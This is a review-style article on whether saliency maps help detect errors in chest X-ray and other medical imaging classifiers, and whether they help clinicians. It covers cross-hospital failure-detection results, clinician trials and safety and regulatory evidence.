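The number of classifiers matters more than the number of images, because a hundred maps from one sound classifier and a hundred from one with a shortcut would compare only those two classifiers. To distinguish approval rates of 80% and 60% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a study needs about 80 classifiers of each kind, with one map from each. About ten of each kind would be enough if the real rates were 90% and 30%, and an owner would want a method with a gap that wide.

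A study in which experts rate saliency maps should report every rater's counts and, for each question, both raw agreement and kappa. Suppose two radiologists each approve 90% of the maps and agree on 84% of them. Chance alone would produce $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ agreement, so kappa is only 0.11. Showing some maps twice, without telling the raters, reveals whether each rater is consistent.

A hospital with one classifier can't train 160 networks, but it can run the two control conditions in an afternoon. Radiologists would review maps from a copy of the classifier with random weights, and maps from other patients with the same finding. If they approve these control maps about as often as the real ones, their approval of the real maps is no reason to trust the classifier.

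## Whether saliency maps help catch errors in use

When a deployed classifier flags an X-ray, nobody knows whether the flag is right. A saliency map can make the system safer if odd-looking maps tend to come with wrong flags and the people who see them make better decisions as a result. Some developers already tell users to treat odd-looking maps as a warning. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* describes a model that distinguishes two kinds of breast tumour on ultrasound images. Its developers advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edge or was mostly blue.

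Researchers call the first half of this problem failure detection, which means identifying which individual predictions are probably wrong when the true labels are unknown. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help with this when a classifier is used at a new hospital.

### Three sites and 303,768 decisions

They trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They ran both models on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made up to twelve decisions per X-ray, one per finding, for a total of 303,768. Depending on the model and the site, 47 to 66% of the findings each model flagged were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

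Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, its anatomical enrichment:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

Enrichment, $E$, is the share of the saliency map's score that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and holds 90% of the score, $E$ is 1.5. A uniform map gets 1. The study compared enrichment with two signals that need no map, the margin and mirror agreement. The margin is the distance between the model's output and its threshold for raising a flag, so it measures confidence. Mirror agreement is how little the predicted probability changes when the X-ray is flipped left to right.

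To score each signal, they used the failure-detection AUROC. Pick one correct decision and one wrong decision at random. The AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}_f=P(s_{\text{correct}}>s_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{correct}}=s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Suppose three correct flags score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.5. The correct flag scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong flag, so the AUROC is 0.67. A useless signal gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means wrong flags tend to score higher than correct ones.

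The table gives results for flagged findings, using Grad-CAM maps. The last two columns are for detectors that combine several signals. Chapagai and colleagues fitted these detectors on half of the NIH test patients and used them unchanged everywhere else.

| Model and site | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | The same plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
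| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Adding enrichment raised the AUROC by 0.005 at most, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, enrichment made the detector clearly worse. The margin alone was the best signal there. Adding mirror agreement lowered the AUROC, and adding enrichment lowered it further, so saliency maps aren't the only signal that can fail to transfer.

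The difference also shows up if a hospital reviews only half of the flags. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Among the half with the largest margin, 42% were wrong, compared with 50% among the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, the half with the highest enrichment had a slightly higher error rate than all the flags together.

Both models' Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomization test, so the maps depended on what the models had learned. This didn't make them useful for finding errors.

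### Why a weight fitted at one hospital misled at another

The combined detector estimates the odds that a flag is correct:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\hat m+\gamma_2\hat g+\gamma_3\hat E$$

Here $\hat m$, $\hat g$ and $\hat E$ are the margin, the change under mirroring and the enrichment, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The weight on enrichment, $\gamma_3$, was −0.071 for DenseNet-121 on the NIH data.

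If two flags differ only in enrichment, one a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the NIH detector gives the flag with the more concentrated map 13% lower odds of being correct. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on the Hanoi data, the weight on enrichment became +0.348, which gives that flag about twice the odds of the other. The NIH detector's weight on enrichment therefore had the wrong sign for the Hanoi flags.

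Much of this change probably comes from the mix of findings. Grad-CAM maps are typically more concentrated on the chest for an enlarged heart (median enrichment 1.9 at the NIH) than for infiltration, which means hazy areas in the lung (median 1.4). Suppose every map has the median enrichment for its finding, and two hospitals have the following invented counts.

| | Enlarged heart, correct | Enlarged heart, wrong | Infiltration, correct | Infiltration, wrong | AUROC of enrichment |
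|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 0.45 |
| Hospital 2 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 0.75 |

Within each finding, all the maps have the same enrichment, so enrichment can't separate correct flags from wrong ones at either hospital. Across findings, it looks slightly misleading at hospital 1 and quite useful at hospital 2 only because the hospitals differ in which finding the model gets right more often.

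The real data show a similar pattern. For individual findings, the median AUROC of DenseNet-121's enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer than the pooled figures of 0.484 and 0.618. Chapagai and colleagues also mention differences in how the hospitals took the X-rays, and noise in the NIH labels, which software extracted from written reports. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction as the Grad-CAM maps, so the cause isn't specific to one saliency method.

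They call the change a reversal, which is a strong word for the NIH result of 0.484, since its confidence interval (0.468 to 0.502) includes chance. It would be safer to say that enrichment gave the hospital almost no information at the NIH and some in Hanoi. Even in Hanoi, a detector with locally fitted weights gained only 0.009 from enrichment, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Why the map adds so little to the score

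For CNNs like DenseNet-121, part of the reason is arithmetic, because the map behind Grad-CAM only rearranges the class score. The score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps $A_k$, each with $H$ by $W$ cells, and changing the order of summation gives

$$z=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)=b+\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)$$

where $z$ is the class score, $b$ is a constant and $M(u,v)=\sum_k w_kA_k(u,v)$ is the class activation map. The score is just the average of the map plus a constant. On a grid of four cells, the maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2, so they belong to exactly the same score. Grad-CAM shows the positive part of this map.

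The overall strength of the map therefore repeats the model's confidence, and only the position of the evidence is new information. Enrichment measures position, and for flagged findings it was almost unrelated to the margin. It still failed to catch errors because position had little to do with correctness. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest too. ViT-B/16 has no such averaging step but gave much the same result, so the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

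### Missed findings

Enrichment did better at detecting findings that DenseNet-121 had missed, but in the reverse direction. Among unflagged findings, its AUROC was 0.35 at the NIH, 0.30 at Stanford and 0.22 in Hanoi, so the model was more likely to have missed a finding when the map was concentrated. Reversing the score raises the Stanford AUROC to 0.70, which is as good as the margin's. Only about 3% of unflagged findings at the NIH and in Hanoi were misses, and 11% at Stanford, so even a raised risk could be low. Chapagai and colleagues interpret concentrated maps for unflagged findings as near misses, in which the evidence was strong but fell short of the threshold.

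With detectors refitted using local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.03 for DenseNet-121 at Stanford, 0.02 in Hanoi, and 0.05 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford. This analysis was added after the planned ones, so the result needs confirmation. Enrichment also wouldn't help a radiologist whose screen shows heatmaps only beside flags, because software would have to compute a map for every finding the model did not flag.

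### What the summary score could not test

Enrichment counts any part of the chest as correct, so a map that marks the wrong lung or a chest drain scores as well as one that marks the lesion. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1. A radiologist can compare the map with a particular shadow, which is a much finer check. The study is strong evidence against using an automatic check of whether the heatmap lies on the chest, but weaker evidence about what people could do with the same maps.

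Chapagai and colleagues also tested only one trained network of each design. They didn't try other summaries of the maps, such as how much saliency methods disagree, and no clinicians read the maps.

### How clinicians decide with and without a map

Heatmaps are meant to reduce the danger that users will follow a model's wrong suggestions, and that danger is large. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

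Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, to test whether heatmaps protect people from a bad model. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Half saw only the model's ratings, and the other half also saw heatmaps. Some ratings came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these models gave about as clear a warning as heatmaps can, because they marked irrelevant features such as low bone density.

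The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so a modest benefit is possible. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants hadn't known that models could be systematically biased, so training might help.

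*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a benefit from saliency maps in two preregistered randomized experiments, one with factory workers who looked for faulty circuit boards and one with radiologists who looked for lung lesions. In another experiment, included in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from the maps wasn't statistically significant.

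| Participants | Accuracy with AI, no map | Accuracy with AI and map |
|---|---|---|
| 457 clinicians, ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| 457 clinicians, biased models | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 48 factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| 113 radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The factory and radiologist figures are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to images with and without a defect or lesion.

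#### Where the radiologists' benefit came from

Senoner and colleagues gave their radiologists 50 X-rays, seven of them with lesions. The model's reported accuracy implies that it missed two lesions and raised three false alarms, so it was right on 45 images and wrong on five. The table gives the share of images the radiologists got right.

| | Model right (45 images) | Model wrong (5 images) |
|---|---|---|
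| Without heatmap | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| With heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

With a heatmap, the average radiologist was right on about four more of the 45 images the model got right, and on slightly fewer of the five it got wrong. The whole benefit came from radiologists following the model more often when it was right. The heatmaps didn't help them catch its errors and may have made this a little harder, although five images are too few to be sure.

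If a model is right on a share $a$ of images and the heatmap has the same effects as here, the change in accuracy is

$$9.7a-6.9(1-a)$$

percentage points. This is 8 points at $a=0.9$, and it turns negative when $a$ is below about 0.42. Only 34 to 53% of the flags in the study by Chapagai and colleagues were right, so a heatmap that makes people agree with the flags could easily do as much harm as good there. The comparison is rough, because the radiologists' figures cover all of the model's predictions and not only its flags.

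The factory workers did catch more errors with heatmaps, overruling 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% without them. Their heatmaps marked places where a product differed from a faultless one. A worker who knows the product can check those places directly, which is probably easier than deciding whether a faint shadow on a lung is a lesion. Here too, the reported accuracy implies the model was wrong on only five of the 200 images.

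#### Newer trials

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the model's diagnosis and its confidence. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap and rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Showing the heatmap first may have contributed to the drop, since participants had to guess which diagnosis it was meant to support. The model was also correct on only 12 of 21 examinations, and the study had no control group.

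In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions lowered their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations that compared parts of the image with training examples lowered it further, to 14.3 days, but that change wasn't significant. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. The clinicians' confidence still rose slightly.

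Experience may matter in other tasks. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. But less experienced users may also be easier to mislead. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, students changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps and qualified radiographers after 14.3%, and the students' accuracy on abnormal examinations fell more than the radiographers' did.

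Two smaller studies point to the same risk. In *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules using explanations based on example images and named attributes. The explanations made them more accurate when the model was right but tended to make them less accurate when it was wrong. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation. But the physicians saw only one correct and one incorrect prediction per type, so that ranking could depend on the cases.

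Some studies that report a benefit couldn't have found this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so agreeing with it was always right. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM and read about 25% faster. But they had already read the same scans without it, which could explain some of both gains.

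### Evidence for a safety argument

A safety argument sets out why a system is safe enough to use and gives evidence for each claim. If one claim is that radiologists will notice wrong flags because they see heatmaps, the evidence has to come from a trial that includes wrong flags. The trial should report how often radiologists follow correct predictions and how often they overrule wrong ones, because overall accuracy can rise even when they overrule wrong predictions less often.

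Other claims need evidence from the hospital where the model will run. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, no heatmap beside a flag could have revealed the most serious failure. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected only one of the 121 X-rays with edema (fluid in the lungs), or 0.8%, compared with 42% at the NIH. The model could still rank patients fairly well by their risk of edema, but the threshold from the NIH was far too high for Stanford.

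A small local test would have exposed this. If the model still detected 42% of cases, the chance of its finding at most one of 20 cases would be about 1 in 4,000. About one in six of the Stanford X-rays showed edema, so radiologists would have had to label roughly 120 X-rays to get 20 cases. Setting a new threshold precisely takes more labeled X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues recommend re-tuning thresholds on a local sample before use.

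Local staff can also affect the results. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100% depending on who held the probe.

The model's confidence is a reasonable basis for deciding which flags to check first, but not for deciding which to hide. If the Hanoi hospitals had dropped the less confident half of DenseNet-121's flags, they would have lost about 168 of the 504 correct ones. Confidence also gives users information they miss in a heatmap. A surgeon in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* said of saliency maps that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

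After deployment, a hospital can monitor how often the model flags each finding, how its confidence scores are distributed, and what its saliency maps highlight, all without waiting for labels. But a change in the maps is hard to interpret. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings tested, while the average over all flags barely changed, so a hospital would have to track each finding separately. In Hanoi, the maps became less concentrated for four of ten findings, although the model ranked patients better there than at the NIH, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. A change in the maps is a good reason to label a new sample, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse.

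Hospitals can monitor people's decisions too. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Hospitals can then count how often the AI's result led a clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one. The review also recommends that the system give no answer for unsuitable images and that clinicians be able to get an expert review.

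### What the rules ask for

Rules and guidance on medical AI, as described in published sources, call for explanations but don't name saliency maps. According to *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the European Union's AI Act will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. A University of Michigan account from the time of the trial by Jabbour and colleagues says US Food and Drug Administration guidance called for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline that Chapagai and colleagues cite, lists explainability among six principles for trustworthy medical AI.

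These descriptions don't appear to require a particular kind of explanation, so a manufacturer might be able to use a written explanation or a list of the measurements that mattered. But they are summaries by researchers and a university, so a manufacturer would have to check the legal texts and current guidance. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also warns that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create unwarranted trust. A heatmap that a manufacturer adds to satisfy a rule therefore needs the same trial with wrong predictions as any other heatmap.
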